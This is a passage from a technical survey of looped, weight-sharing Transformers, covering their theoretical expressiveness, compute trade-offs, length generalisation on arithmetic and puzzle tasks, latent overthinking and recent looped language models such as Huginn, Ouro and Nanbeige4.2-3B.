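After three loops, the last block holds the original network's output. To reproduce a stack of L layers of width d, the shared layer needs a state about L × d wide. A weight matrix on that state has L² blocks of d² entries, but only about L of the blocks are nonzero. The shared matrix is about L times as large as the weights it replaces if the zeros are stored, and about the same size if they are not.

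The amount of computation rises even if the network skips the zeros, because each loop updates all L blocks but only one of them receives a new result. Simulating 30 layers takes 30 loops of 30 layer computations each, or 900 instead of 30.

*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* proves that one repeated layer can simulate R distinct layers with little increase in width. If the original network has width d and bounded activations, the construction uses a width of d + R + 2, but R times as many attention heads and a feed-forward part about R times as large. For 24 layers of width 1,024, the width rises to 1,050. The extra dimensions leave room for a counter that selects which layer to simulate at each step.

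Both constructions show that weight sharing loses no expressive power, but neither makes the network deeper. A fourth loop would not change any block in the table above.

### Fixed weights that can imitate any small stack

In these constructions the shared weights still depend on the network they simulate. Liu, Andoni and Hsu (2026), in *Fixed Universal Transformers*, prove a stronger result. They build a looped network whose internal weights are all 0 or 1 and never change. To imitate a particular target network, one changes only the embedding matrix, which turns input tokens into numbers. The embedding acts as a program, although each fixed network can imitate only targets with a given number of layers and heads and a given width. (Their term "universal transformer" has nothing to do with the 2018 model.)

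The basic version covers networks that consist only of attention. In such a network, attention combines rows of the state matrix, one per position, while the value weights combine columns. The two operations don't interfere, so the value weights can all act at the start. With one head per layer, the output of an L-layer target is

```
output = A_L ··· A_2 A_1 × X × W_1 W_2 ··· W_L
```

Here X is the input, A_l contains the attention weights of layer l, and W_l is that layer's combined value and output matrix.

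For each layer l, the embedding stores the product of the earlier value matrices with that layer's query and key matrices. It also stores the full product W_1 ··· W_L. In the first loop, the fixed network reads the queries and keys for layer 1 from the front of its state and computes the same attention weights as the target. Its value matrix then moves the remaining query and key blocks forward by one place, so the queries and keys for layer 2 are at the front for the second loop. After L loops, the output block has passed through the same sequence of attention steps as the target's state.

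With input width d_in and head size d, the looped version needs a width of 2Ld + d_in for one head. For H heads, where H is at least 2, the width is

```
m = 2Hd × (1 + H + H² + ... + H^(L−1)) + d_in × H^L
```

The exponential growth comes from the number of routes through the network. Information can pass through any head in each layer, which gives H^L routes. Each route multiplies the input by different weights, so the embedding has to store a separate product for each.

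The table works out the sizes for a target with three layers, an input width of 8 and a head size of 8.

| | One head | Two heads |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in the target network | 768 | 1,536 |
| Width of the fixed looped network | 56 | 288 |
| Its internal and output weights, counting zeros | 4,480 | 177,408 |
| Ones among them | 64 | 360 |
| Numbers in the embedding | 448 | 2,304 |

The two-head network has 115 times as many fixed weights as its target if all entries are counted, but fewer than a quarter as many if only nonzero entries are counted. Its embedding is larger than the target. The embedding is smaller than the target with one head, because several consecutive linear maps merge into one product.

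The exponential width rules out the construction for models of ordinary size. Eight heads and 12 layers give about 69 billion routes. Liu and colleagues also prove that any such network that reproduces the target's attention weights needs a width of at least H^(L/2), which is 262,144 here. Packing layers side by side avoids this growth because the shared layer can have more heads than any one layer of its target, and its weights can be chosen for that target.

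The theorem extends to residual connections, which count as one more head, and to gated feed-forward layers, which need a greater width. The proof fails with layer normalisation, because copying the state into a wider space changes the mean and spread that normalisation uses. Normalisation still helped in experiments. Liu and colleagues trained only the embedding and output matrices of the unlooped version, on a task that requires two successive look-ups in a string. Accuracy was 33.2% with attention alone and 100% with residual connections and normalisation.

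### Changing the depth after training

In practice, sharing weights across layers lets a Transformer get deeper without adding parameters. In an ordinary Transformer of width 1,024, each additional layer adds about 12.6 million weights to train. A looped model can go deeper after training with the weights it already has, as the appendix to *Universal Transformers* points out.

*Parcae* (2026), a study of how looped language models scale, found that the gains from adding loops at test time level off predictably across model sizes. During training, the best loop count grew roughly as the 0.4th power of the compute budget, so with ten times the compute, the best loop count was about 2.5 times as high.

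### Two ways to compare

An ordinary layer of width d has about 12d² weights, so a stack of 24 layers at width 1,024 has about 302 million. A designer can replace it with a single shared layer in two ways:

- Keep the width at 1,024 and loop 24 times. The amount of arithmetic stays the same, but the model has only 12.6 million weights in which to store what it learns.
- Keep all 302 million weights. The layer must then be about 5,000 numbers wide, and each loop costs as much as the whole original stack, so 24 loops cost 24 times as much.

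Looping therefore has the advantage at equal parameters but not at equal compute, where separate layers do better. Real designs fall in between, because they loop a block of several layers a few times. *LoopMTP* (2026), for example, reports that looping three to nine times takes about 2.5 to 7 times the computation of an unlooped model of the same size. Matching compute requires shrinking the looped model elsewhere. *SMELT* (2026) runs the middle six of 12 layers twice, for a total of 18 layer computations, and reduces the width from 1,280 to 1,056 to offset the extra six.

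### The results of 2018

*Universal Transformers* compares a looped model with a standard Transformer that has the same number of parameters on English-to-German translation. The looped model scored 28.9 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100, and the standard Transformer scored 28.0. By the arithmetic above, the looped model needed more computation for each pass through all its steps. Adding the halting mechanism made translation slightly worse.

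Dehghani and colleagues also tested their model on LAMBADA, where a model must read a whole passage to predict its last word. The table gives perplexity, which measures a model's uncertainty about the next word, so lower is better. The control text is similar but unfiltered, so predicting most of its words doesn't require the wider context.

| Model | Control text | LAMBADA test | Accuracy on LAMBADA |
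|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 142 | 7,321 | 0% |
| Looped, 6 steps | 131 | 319 | 17% |
| Looped, 8 steps | 129 | 202 | 18% |
| Looped, 9 steps | 129 | 239 | 17% |
| Looped, with halting | 130 | 142 | 19% |

Dehghani and colleagues trained the versions with eight and nine fixed steps to check whether the model with halting, which averaged 8.2 steps, did better only because it ran longer. It outperformed both, so they suggest that halting acts as a regulariser by encouraging the model to use few steps on some words. On the control text, the looped models performed almost identically, and only modestly better than the Transformer.

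These advantages did not carry over to general language modelling. According to *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Lan et al. (2020) and Mohtashami et al. (2023) found that looped models had worse perplexity than unlooped models with the same compute. The paper gives this as the main reason researchers had ignored looping for language models.

### Worse recall, better chains of assignments

*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* revived interest by measuring more than perplexity. It trained 24-layer models with about a billion parameters on 250 billion tokens, and compared them with looped models of the same total depth and shallower unlooped models. The last three columns of the table show accuracy in percent.

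| Model | Perplexity | Questions from memory | Math word problems | Reasoning primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 separate layers | 7.40 | 11.2 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12 layers, run once | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12 layers, run twice | 7.90 | 9.3 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 4 layers, run once | 10.12 | 1.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| 4 layers, run six times | 8.79 | 6.7 | 24.8 | 56.9 |

At equal parameters, looping helped on every measure. At equal compute (the comparison with the top row), looped models were worse at predicting text and at answering questions from memory, but better at the reasoning primitives. In these tests, the model follows a chain of assignments such as a = 1, b = 2, c = a, d = b and then gives the value of d. Here, four layers run six times did better than the full model, which has six times as many layers. Results on word problems were mixed.

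The pattern fits the idea that storing facts takes weights, while following a chain mainly takes sequential steps. A smaller experiment in the same work separates the effects of weights and steps more cleanly. One layer trained to run 12 times added 32 three-digit numbers with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 100% for 12 separate layers and 0% for one layer run once.

Strict sharing may not be necessary for the benefit. The same study trained a 24-layer model with separate weights and a penalty that pushed successive four-layer blocks to resemble each other. Its perplexity was 7.38, about the same as without the penalty, and its scores rose to 36.4 on word problems and 57.2 on the primitives. But with a penalty a tenth as strong, the score on the primitives was 42.5, below the ordinary model's. Differences of a few points between single runs therefore mean little.

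### The price of a loop at equal compute

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, used 116 training runs to measure how much models lose by sharing weights across layers. Every model performed 20 layer computations per token. The first two and last two layers always had their own weights, and the 16 computations between them came from a block that ran once, twice, four times or eight times. Models of the same width therefore needed almost the same compute per token, but those that repeated the block had fewer weights.

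| Runs of the shared block | Layers in the block | Weights relative to the unlooped model | Extra loss at equal compute, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 100% | none |
| 2 | 8 | 61% | 0.03 to 0.06 |
| 4 | 4 | 41% | 0.05 to 0.08 |
| 8 | 2 | 31% | 0.09 to 0.12 |

A nat is a unit of prediction error, and an extra 0.06 nats raises perplexity by about 6%. The model with four runs still trailed by 0.061 nats when given 20 times the largest budget in the main experiment.

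Schwethelm and colleagues summarise the cost in a formula for the loss L:

```
L = E + A × (N_once + r^φ × N_rec)^(−α) + B × D^(−β)
```

N_once is the number of weights that run once, N_rec the number in the shared block, r the number of times that block runs and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are fitted constants. If φ were 1, each run of the shared block would help as much as a block of new weights, and if φ were 0, the extra runs would add nothing. The fit gives φ = 0.46, so four runs help as much as about 1.9 separate blocks. A looped model with 410 million weights that runs its shared block four times performs about as well as an unlooped one with 580 million, but takes as much compute to train as an unlooped one with a billion.

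φ depends on the design and rose to 0.65 with hyperconnections, which carry two parallel streams of information between loops. With this design, models that ran the block twice sometimes matched or beat the unlooped baseline, but the baseline lacked hyperconnections and might also have improved with them. On word problems and reasoning primitives, Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference beyond the variation between runs, even in their largest models. The reasoning advantage at equal compute is therefore less certain than the disadvantage in predicting text.

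*Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that plain looped models scale strictly worse than ordinary ones at equal compute. Looped mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their weights, scaled better than ordinary dense models. In one test, a looped model with 216 million weights scored 37.1, against 36.9 for a dense model with 246 million. But mixture-of-experts models without loops scaled better still, so the gain over dense models came from the experts.

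*How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) reports that two-loop models trained on 80 tokens per parameter reached a given loss with less total compute than unlooped models trained on 160. Both use about the same compute per parameter, since a second loop doubles the compute per token. The result applies to models trained on far more data than their size would justify if training compute were the only concern. Developers train this way when they want a small model that needs little memory and compute to run, and in that regime a second loop can be a better use of training compute than more data.

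### Loops that pass memory forward

Zhu, Wang and colleagues report in *Mixture-of-Loops Transformer* (November 2026) that looped models beat ordinary ones across several sizes. In their main design, U-MoLT, each loop starts again from the token embeddings and uses attention to read what the previous loop computed at earlier positions, whereas each loop in the 2018 model continues from the previous loop's state. Half of the layers loop, and the other half run once at the end to make the prediction.

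Zhu and colleagues trained each model on 400 billion tokens, alongside ordinary models of similar size with the OLMo3 design. With 700 million parameters, U-MoLT had an average accuracy of 59.1% on ten tasks, compared with 56.6% for OLMo3, and a lower perplexity (14.86 versus 15.64). Its average accuracy was also higher with 1.5 billion parameters (62.6% versus 61.2%) and in a 3-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model (62.2% versus 60.1%). The 700-million-parameter U-MoLT reached OLMo3's final loss after 232.8 billion tokens, about 1.7 times fewer than OLMo3 was trained on.

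These comparisons use roughly equal token counts and model sizes, but not equal training compute. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on models of 113 million parameters, a second loop doubled the computation and raised the time per training step from 494 to 942 milliseconds. If a second loop also doubles the computation at 700 million parameters, training on 232.8 billion tokens takes as much compute as ordinary training on about 466 billion. U-MoLT would then need about 16% more compute than OLMo3 to reach the same loss.

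U-MoLT's design removes the extra running time that looping normally adds. A token reads only earlier positions from the previous loop, so the network can process each new token once, using stored results. For a prompt of 4,096 tokens and 64 decoding steps, a 113-million-parameter U-MoLT took 997 milliseconds, compared with 1,001 for OLMo3 and 1,974 for an ordinary looped model with two loops. Processing each new token only once left the prediction loss on held-out text almost unchanged.

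The design that reduces the compute needed for decoding also limits, in theory, what the model can compute. Zhu and colleagues prove that the result at the first position stops changing after two loops, and the result at each later position stops changing one loop after those before it. On an input of n tokens, nothing changes after n + 1 loops. The model therefore cannot internally run a simulation that needs half a million loops on a thousand tokens, like the parentheses machine described earlier. It can compute for longer only by writing more tokens. U-MoLT shares weights across loops, as the 2018 design does, but it loses that design's ability to make use of an unlimited number of loops.

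## Whether trained looped networks learn procedures that hold on longer inputs

The universality proofs for looped networks use weights set by hand. They show that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent finds them. Experimenters usually check whether it does by training a network on short inputs and testing it on longer ones. A network that has learned a general procedure for addition should add 200-digit numbers as reliably as 20-digit ones, if it runs enough loops.

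### Training on 40 symbols and testing on 400

*Universal Transformers* reports an early test of this kind. Dehghani and colleagues trained networks on 40-symbol sequences to copy, reverse and add strings of decimal digits, then tested them on 400-symbol sequences. They started numbering positions at a random offset in each example to encourage the networks to rely on relative positions. The table gives the percentage of test sequences each network got entirely right and, in brackets, the percentage of individual symbols it got right. The LSTM is a recurrent network.

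| Model | Copy | Reverse | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 9 (45) | 11 (66) | 0 (8) |
| Transformer | 3 (53) | 6 (13) | 0 (7) |
| Universal Transformer | 35 (91) | 46 (96) | 2 (34) |
| Neural GPU | 100 (100) | 100 (100) | 100 (100) |

Looping clearly helped, but the looped model did not learn a copying procedure that holds at ten times the training length. It copied about a third of the 400-symbol sequences perfectly and got about 86% of the symbols right in the rest. With independent errors at its overall accuracy of 91% per symbol, almost no sequence would be perfect, so something went wrong in particular sequences and then affected many symbols.

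The Neural GPU's perfect scores come from a training curriculum that the other models did not have, so the scores are not evidence that its architecture is better.

Dehghani and colleagues also tested their model on predicting the output of short computer programs. The looped model got 63% of general programs right, against 29% for the Transformer and 12% for the LSTM. On programs with control flow it scored 100%, against 66% for the Transformer, and both scored 100% on addition. It also copied, doubled and reversed strings of up to 55 symbols without error, while the Transformer scored 63%, 55% and 26% on those tasks. These tests limit the size of the problem, for example to five-digit numbers and two levels of nesting, so they measure how well a network learns a task within that range. A looped model that adds five-digit numbers perfectly can still get almost every sum wrong when the sequence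 is 400 symbols long.

### Rare long carries

The Neural GPU, the convolutional network behind the 2018 universality argument, had the best early results on longer inputs. Kaiser and Sutskever trained it to add and multiply binary numbers of up to 20 bits and found no errors on 2,000-bit numbers. A recurrent network with a stack got 88% of 100-bit sums right and none of the 200-bit ones.

Training used a curriculum that moved on to longer numbers only when the network got most of the current length right. To make optimisation easier, the network also started with six sets of weights, used in rotation, and a growing penalty forced the sets to become identical. Without this step, the network had trouble fitting even the training data for multiplication. Kaiser and Sutskever ran 729 training runs for each task and reported the best. Usually only a few worked at 2,000 bits, though many more worked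 at 200. They failed to train a network for long decimal multiplication.

Price and colleagues later trained a network to multiply decimal numbers by teaching it multiplication in base 2, then base 4, then base 10. Afterward, they looked for inputs on which apparently perfect networks fail. Adding 1 to 9,999,999 requires a carry to travel through seven digits. When random decimal numbers are added, a carry passes through a position only if the two digits there add up to nine, which happens one time in ten. A seven-digit carry therefore appears in roughly one of every 100,000 random sums of 100-digit numbers. A network that cannot handle such a carry can still score above 99% on random tests. Most of the trained networks failed when a carry had to pass through more than about six digits.

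Networks trained on examples with long carries could handle longer carries, but only up to a limit. The training numbers had 20 digits, so their carries could be at most 20 steps long. The networks usually learned carries up to that length and failed at 30 steps.

Price and colleagues also trained a decimal addition network from 1,121 different random starting points and recorded the carry length at which each began to fail more than half the time. For 94% of the networks, this limit was between seven and nine digits. Another 5.5% reached at least 33 digits, and the best reached 112. By a rough extrapolation, finding a network that handles 1,000-digit carries would take about 200 million training runs. Suitable weights exist, since a cellular automaton can pass a carry along indefinitely, but training from a random start rarely finds them.

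One network trained to multiply had less than 1% error on random 100-digit numbers, but it got 38 of the 100 products of two single digits wrong when each digit had a long row of leading zeros. It could multiply 2 by 2, but not when both numbers were padded with zeros to 100 digits.

Average accuracy on random inputs is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned an algorithm. It is especially weak evidence that the network can simulate a Turing machine, because each step of the simulation depends on the one before, as in a long carry.

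### Matching the loop count to the input length

The 2018 looped model had to learn both what to do in each loop and, with the halting unit, when to stop. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (Fan, Du and colleagues, 2024) removed the second problem during training by supplying the number of loops each input needs, which is n for the parity of n bits.

Their block can solve parity by shifting the input one place to the right in every loop and combining the bit that reaches the answer position with the result so far. For the string 1011, the answer position receives 1, 1, 0 and 1 in turn, and its value starts at 0 and becomes 1, 0, 0 and then 1. The final 1 means the number of ones is odd. This takes four loops, two more than the pairing method described earlier, but the same step works at every length.

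Training compares the network's output with the correct answer only after the prescribed number of loops and gives it no intermediate results. However, the same block has to produce the right answer after four loops on four-bit strings and after five loops on five-bit strings, which favours a step that it can repeat. The network also adds the original input to its state in every loop. It has no positional encoding, so longer inputs do not introduce position labels that were absent from training.

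Fan and colleagues trained Transformers on inputs of fewer than 20 symbols. The looped model computed parity almost perfectly on strings of more than 40 bits. It also copied and added binary numbers almost perfectly at lengths ten greater than the longest in training, where an ordinary Transformer 20 times as deep as the looped block failed. A Transformer that shared weights but always looped 20 times did better than the ordinary one on addition, copying and multiplication, but worse than the model that varied its number of loops, so sharing weights explains only part of the gain.

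The number of loops came from outside the network in the main tests too. Fan and colleagues also tried running the network for a fixed maximum number of loops and keeping its most confident output. When they chose that output separately for each input, this worked almost as well as supplying the number of loops on tasks such as addition and copying, where the answer stopped changing after the network had found it. It worked less well on tasks where the answer kept changing. They tested only problems that can be solved by repeating one step, and only lengths a few times greater than those in training.

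*What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones* (2025) also found that a looped attention model outperformed a single attention layer on longer sequences from a synthetic language. Accuracy did not fall steadily with length for either model, and even rose slightly, so the longer sequences may not have been harder.

### Why trained loops break down

Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) examined the internal computations of such networks in *Beyond the Training Horizon*. They trained small looped Transformers to predict the final state from inputs of up to 12 tokens containing a starting state and a list of operations. In one task, the states are entities in a knowledge graph and each operation is a relation to follow. These tasks don't require a Turing machine, since the running state has a fixed number of possible values and a finite automaton can therefore solve them at any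 input length.

In Fan and colleagues' design, the position that gives the answer also stores the current entity. In each loop, its attention moves one relation to the right, and it replaces the entity with the next one. Liang and colleagues tested this account by replacing the stored entity with one from a different example. The network then applied the next relation in its own input to the new entity. On inputs of 15 tokens, three tokens longer than in training, the stored entity was correct at every step.

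The procedure failed on 30-token inputs, where the network chose the correct next entity only 5.5% of the time on average at steps 12 to 19. When Liang and colleagues replaced the stored state with the state from the same loop of a run on a 20-token input that began the same way, accuracy rose to 83.6%. So the network could still perform each step, but its stored state had become unusable.

A second design trains with a loop count that does not depend on the input length and stores each intermediate entity at a separate position. After too many loops, a stored entity can still be readable but no longer usable for the next step. In one test, Liang and colleagues could still read an old entity from the network's state 97% of the time, but the network's score for applying the next relation fell from 0.650 to 0.038. Adding one fixed vector to the old state raised the score to 0.698. The network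 therefore has to keep the right information in a form that the next loop can use.

Hand-built constructions avoid this kind of decay because each loop ends with exact values. In Musat's network, for instance, the numbers that store the tape and the machine's state are 0 or 1 after every step. Ordinary training on final answers doesn't require exact values, so small deviations can build up, and Liang and colleagues found little sign that the networks repair their errors. Even with a constant 1% chance of an unrepaired error at each step, a network completes 100 steps 37% of the time and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. To have a 50% chance of finishing the 502,003 steps that the parentheses machine takes on 500 nested pairs, a network would need an error rate of about 1.4 in a million per step.

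Correct answers on longer inputs can also come from shortcuts. In one task, each operation multiplies the current number by the next multiplier in a list, adds 1, and keeps the remainder after division by M. If M is 50 and two consecutive multipliers are 10 and 5, the result is 6 whatever the number was before, so a network can ignore everything earlier in the list. If M is prime, multipliers other than 0 never erase information. Networks with Fan and colleagues' design succeeded on longer inputs for every composite M that Liang and colleagues tried, but for only one of the three primes, 11. When M was 50, they gave correct final answers even though the earlier intermediate values were hard to find in their states.

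### Puzzle solvers on grids of one size

Apart from language models, the looped networks that attracted the most attention in 2025 and 2026 are small puzzle solvers. They run for hundreds of layers, but nearly all their tests use inputs the same size as those in training. In Sudoku-Extreme, a standard benchmark, every puzzle is a 9 × 9 grid. Training uses 1,000 puzzles, with about a thousand rearranged copies of each, and testing uses about 423,000. Tests on a fixed grid can show that a network keeps improving the same 81 cells with more loops, but not that it can use a longer tape.

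*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced HRM, a network with 27 million parameters and two recurrent Transformer modules. One module updates its state several times for each update of the other. A complete run of this double loop is called a segment, and the model passes its state through up to 16 segments, for an effective depth of 384 layers. During training, each segment must predict the full solution, a method called deep supervision. Gradients do not flow back from one segment to the previous one, which limits memory use.

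HRM solved 55.0% of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles, 74.5% of hard 30 × 30 mazes and 40.3% of ARC-AGI-1 tasks. Of the puzzle papers, the HRM paper comes closest to the claim made in 2018. Wang and colleagues write that language models "are not Turing-complete" because of their fixed depth, and describe HRM as an advance "toward universal computation". They limit the statement about language models to a single pass, where it is correct. It would not hold for a model that can write an unlimited chain of thought. HRM's results all come from grids of at most 900 cells and runs of at most 16 segments. At finite precision, the linear-space bound applies to HRM however many segments it runs.

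HRM's halting unit does not determine the length of the computation at test time either. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) reports that HRM uses the unit only in training, where it cuts the average number of segments on Sudoku to fewer than two, and always runs all 16 segments at test time.

Later papers make weaker claims. Gao and colleagues say only that their Universal Reasoning Model belongs to a family of models that are theoretically more expressive than fixed-depth Transformers. Their evidence is accuracy on ARC-AGI and Sudoku.

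### How much of the gain comes from recurrence

Jolicoeur-Martineau replaced HRM's two networks with a single two-layer network, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). TRM keeps a draft answer and a separate scratch state. It updates the scratch state six times, then the draft once, and runs this cycle three times in each of up to 16 rounds of deep supervision. The table shows how changes to this design affect accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme.

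| Version | Layers run per round | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| HRM | 24 | 55.0 |
| TRM | 42 | 87.4 |
| TRM with two networks instead of one | 42 | 82.4 |
| TRM with four layers and half as many scratch updates | 48 | 79.5 |
| TRM with self-attention | 42 | 74.7 |
| TRM with two scratch updates and two cycles | 12 | 73.7 |
| TRM with gradients through only the last updates | 42 | 56.5 |

Reducing the number of repetitions lowers the score by 13.7 points, so recurrence inside a round matters. Gradient flow matters more, since a network that performs the same number of steps scores 30.9 points lower if gradients pass only through its final updates. The best version has no attention and instead mixes information between cells with a layer whose weights are sized for the 81-cell grid. It therefore cannot accept a longer input without new weights, and it is not a looped Transformer in the sense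 of the universality theorems.

An independent analysis of HRM by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Jolicoeur-Martineau cites, attributes most of the gain to repeated rounds of deep supervision. On ARC-AGI, these rounds raised accuracy from 19% to 39%, while the two-speed loop inside each round raised it only from 35.7% to 39.0%. The rounds are also recurrent, since each applies the same weights to the state left by the previous one, so the result counts against HRM's particular hierarchy but does not show that recurrence is unimportant.

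*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) supports this reading. HRM and two simpler looped Transformers steadily reduced the number of wrong cells in their answers over 16 steps. A plain Transformer and a GRU, an older kind of recurrent network, did not improve with more steps and still had more than 30 wrong cells.

Gao and colleagues made the most direct comparison at equal compute. A four-layer block looped eight times solved 40.0% of ARC-AGI-1 tasks on the first attempt. An ordinary Transformer with 32 separate layers of the same width, which needs the same computation but eight times as many parameters, solved 23.75%. The looped model also beat a 64-layer network of half the width, which solved 18.25%.

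The reverse is true in general language modelling, where separate layers do better at equal compute. A plausible reason is that the puzzle models learn from few original examples and have little to memorise, so extra weights help less and cause more overfitting. Some of the gap may also arise because large ordinary networks are hard to train on so little data, since a 16-layer network of width 1,024 with the same compute solved nothing on the first attempt.

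Looping is only part of the explanation. When Gao and colleagues replaced the gated activation in the feed-forward layers of their full model with a simpler one, accuracy fell 24 points, from 53.75% to 29.75%. The gap between looped and unlooped models was 16 points. Accuracy also depended on how many loops the gradients passed through during training. In a two-layer model with eight loops, it was 36.25% with gradients through all the loops, 39.5% with gradients through the last five, and 22.5% with gradients through only the last one.

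### Loops that undo a correct answer

A network that simulates a Turing machine keeps its result after the machine halts, but many trained looped networks lose theirs. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (Li, Muhtar et al., 2026) calls this latent overthinking, in which later loops overwrite correct intermediate results and can undo a finished solution.

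When a self-attention TRM was run on Sudoku-Extreme far beyond its training depth of 504 layers, its accuracy peaked at 62.2% after 468 layers and fell to 58.1% after 1,872. In the second half of that run, 20.9% of the empty cells that the network had filled in correctly became wrong at least once.

Looped networks can lose earlier results because each loop passes on only its latest output, so a result survives only if every later loop reproduces it. Deep supervision trains the network to give a correct answer after each round up to the training limit, but does not directly train its behavior in later rounds. Once TRM had solved a puzzle, its state changed by only about 3% per update, but the changes then grew again to about 10%. After 36 further updates, the network had lost 19.7% of the solutions.

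The state was also unstable in a stronger sense. When Li and colleagues changed it by one part in 10,000, the difference from the original run became as large as the state itself within 12 updates, so it roughly doubled with each update. At that rate, even a 32-bit rounding error would grow to the size of the state in about 22 updates. In the finite-precision constructions described earlier, by contrast, each step removes small errors.

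However, overthinking depends on the trained model. In the same study, another TRM, retrained with its published recipe, scored 83.65% after 24,960 layers, compared with 73.6% under its usual test procedure. The test settings differed, but the scores show that passing on the latest output does not always make very long runs harmful.

### Averages, fixed points and recall

Li and colleagues' remedy, InfiLoop, lets the network keep part of its old state. The block's output in loop t, called z, no longer replaces the state h. Instead the network moves h part of the way towards z:

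```
γ_t = e_t / ( β × D_(t−1) + e_t )
h_t = h_(t−1) + γ_t × ( z_t − h_(t−1) )
D_t = β × D_(t−1) + e_t
```

Here e_t is a weight that a small learned scorer gives to the new output, β is a learned decay rate, and D is the decayed total of all earlier weights. The network needs to store only h and D, or equivalent running totals, so memory does not grow with the number of loops.

With β at 0.44 and equal weights for all outputs, the step size γ settles at 0.56, so each update moves the state slightly more than halfway to the new output. γ rises to 0.93 if the scorer gives the next output ten times the usual weight, and falls to 0.11 if it gives a tenth. In trained networks, the average step was about 0.40 during the search for a solution and 0.91 in the update that completed it. It then returned to 0.56, but the state hardly changed because the new outputs already agreed with it. Every puzzle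 InfiLoop solved was still solved 36 updates later, even after random disturbances of up to 30% of the state.

The score accounts for some of the improvement. A version trained without it, which averages recent outputs, solved 84.1% of puzzles after 1,872 layers, compared with 90.9% for the full model. Much of the gain over the overthinking TRM may come from averaging, although InfiLoop's block also contains a convolution that the attention version of TRM lacks.

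InfiLoop's headline score on Sudoku-Extreme is 97.9%, compared with 87.4% for the best TRM. The study of very long runs uses a different test setting and gives lower scores:

| Layers run | InfiLoop accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| 936 | 86.5 |
| 1,872 | 90.9 |
| 3,744 | 92.4 |
| 24,960 | 92.74 |

Accuracy keeps rising beyond 20,000 layers, about 40 times the depth used in training, but the last 21,000 layers add only a third of a percentage point. Puzzle difficulty affects accuracy much more. After 1,872 layers, InfiLoop solved every puzzle in the test sample with 52 or fewer empty cells, but only 59.5% of those with 60. The small gain from further depth suggests that most of the remaining failures are not due to a lack of steps. Li and colleagues claim that added depth improves reasoning, but they do not claim universality.

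Another approach changes the training targets so that a correct answer is a fixed point, a state that the loop maps to itself. *Proximal Targets* (2026) applies this to Sudoku puzzles with so few clues that they have thousands of valid solutions. Training towards one particular solution would penalise the network for finding another. The method gives the network's current draft to an ordinary search program, which changes only as many cells as its search needs to reach a valid grid, and uses the result as the target for the next pass. In one example, the program changed 54 cells of the first draft, then 21, 8 and finally none. Once the draft is valid, the target is the draft itself, so training teaches the network to leave it unchanged. The trained loop still solved between 97.6% and 99.6% of puzzles with its weights rounded to eight, six or four bits, but it failed with three-bit weights.

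A third remedy predates looped puzzle solvers. In 2022, Bansal and colleagues observed overthinking in recurrent networks and reduced it with a method they call recall, which supplies the original problem again at every step. Fan and colleagues do the same by adding the input to the state in each loop. Unlike InfiLoop, which preserves the partial answer, recall preserves the original problem.

Neither the choice of recall nor the choice of normalisation makes training reliable by itself. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) reports one design that solved every test problem in a running-total task at one learning rate. At a learning rate ten times higher, it solved 29.1% on average, with a standard deviation of 46.8 points between runs. This spread means some runs learned the task almost perfectly and others hardly at all.

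Looped language models can also find the right answer and then fail to give it. In two examples from *Language Models Can Manufacture and Scale Looped Transformers via Weight Rewriting* (2026), a model that ran eight loops per token, more than in training, reached the answer and then kept rechecking it until it ran out of tokens. The correct final answers remained nearly as probable as at the model's best depth, while the full worked solutions became less probable. By twelve loops, the model wrote "wait" and repeated lines much more often. A language-model agent found a change to the weights that made the model commit to its answer in both examples. The researchers chose these examples by hand from problems where the original model ran out of tokens and the edited one was right.

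## What the theorems imply for looped language models in use

Released looped language models run their shared layers between two and a few dozen times for each token. The 2018 argument for universality requires this loop count to grow with the prompt, but developers fix or cap it in advance. These models can still compute for longer on harder problems by writing more tokens, as ordinary models do.

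### Looped language models since 2025

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, introduced Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters trained on 800 billion tokens. Huginn runs two layers once, loops a block of four layers, then runs two final layers once (*Not All Loops Cost the Same*, 2026). It usually loops 32 times, so each token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. Geiping and colleagues found that extra loops raised scores on reasoning tests up to the point where Huginn did as much arithmetic per token as a model with 50 billion parameters, though its answers were not necessarily as good.

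*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) introduced Ouro, which has no separate first and last layers and loops its entire stack four times. Its developers trained versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters on up to 7.7 trillion tokens, and report that they match ordinary models of up to 12 billion parameters on a wide range of tests. Their controlled experiments suggest that looping improves how the model manipulates knowledge but not how much it stores, which fits the comparisons of looped and unlooped models described earlier.

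*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026), which compares eight such models, distinguishes two designs. Huginn receives the prompt again in every loop, whereas Ouro receives it once and carries it forward only in the looped state.

*Nanbeige4.2-3B* (July 2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that the Nanbeige LLM Lab at the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin trained on 28 trillion tokens. The model runs its whole stack of layers twice. Before any fine-tuning, it scored 92.7% on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, against 85.9% for its predecessor. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test of knowledge and reasoning, it scored 63.8% against 47.6%. The developers also enlarged and changed the training data, so these gains can't be attributed to looping alone. They chose two passes because further passes added little, slowed training and made it less stable.

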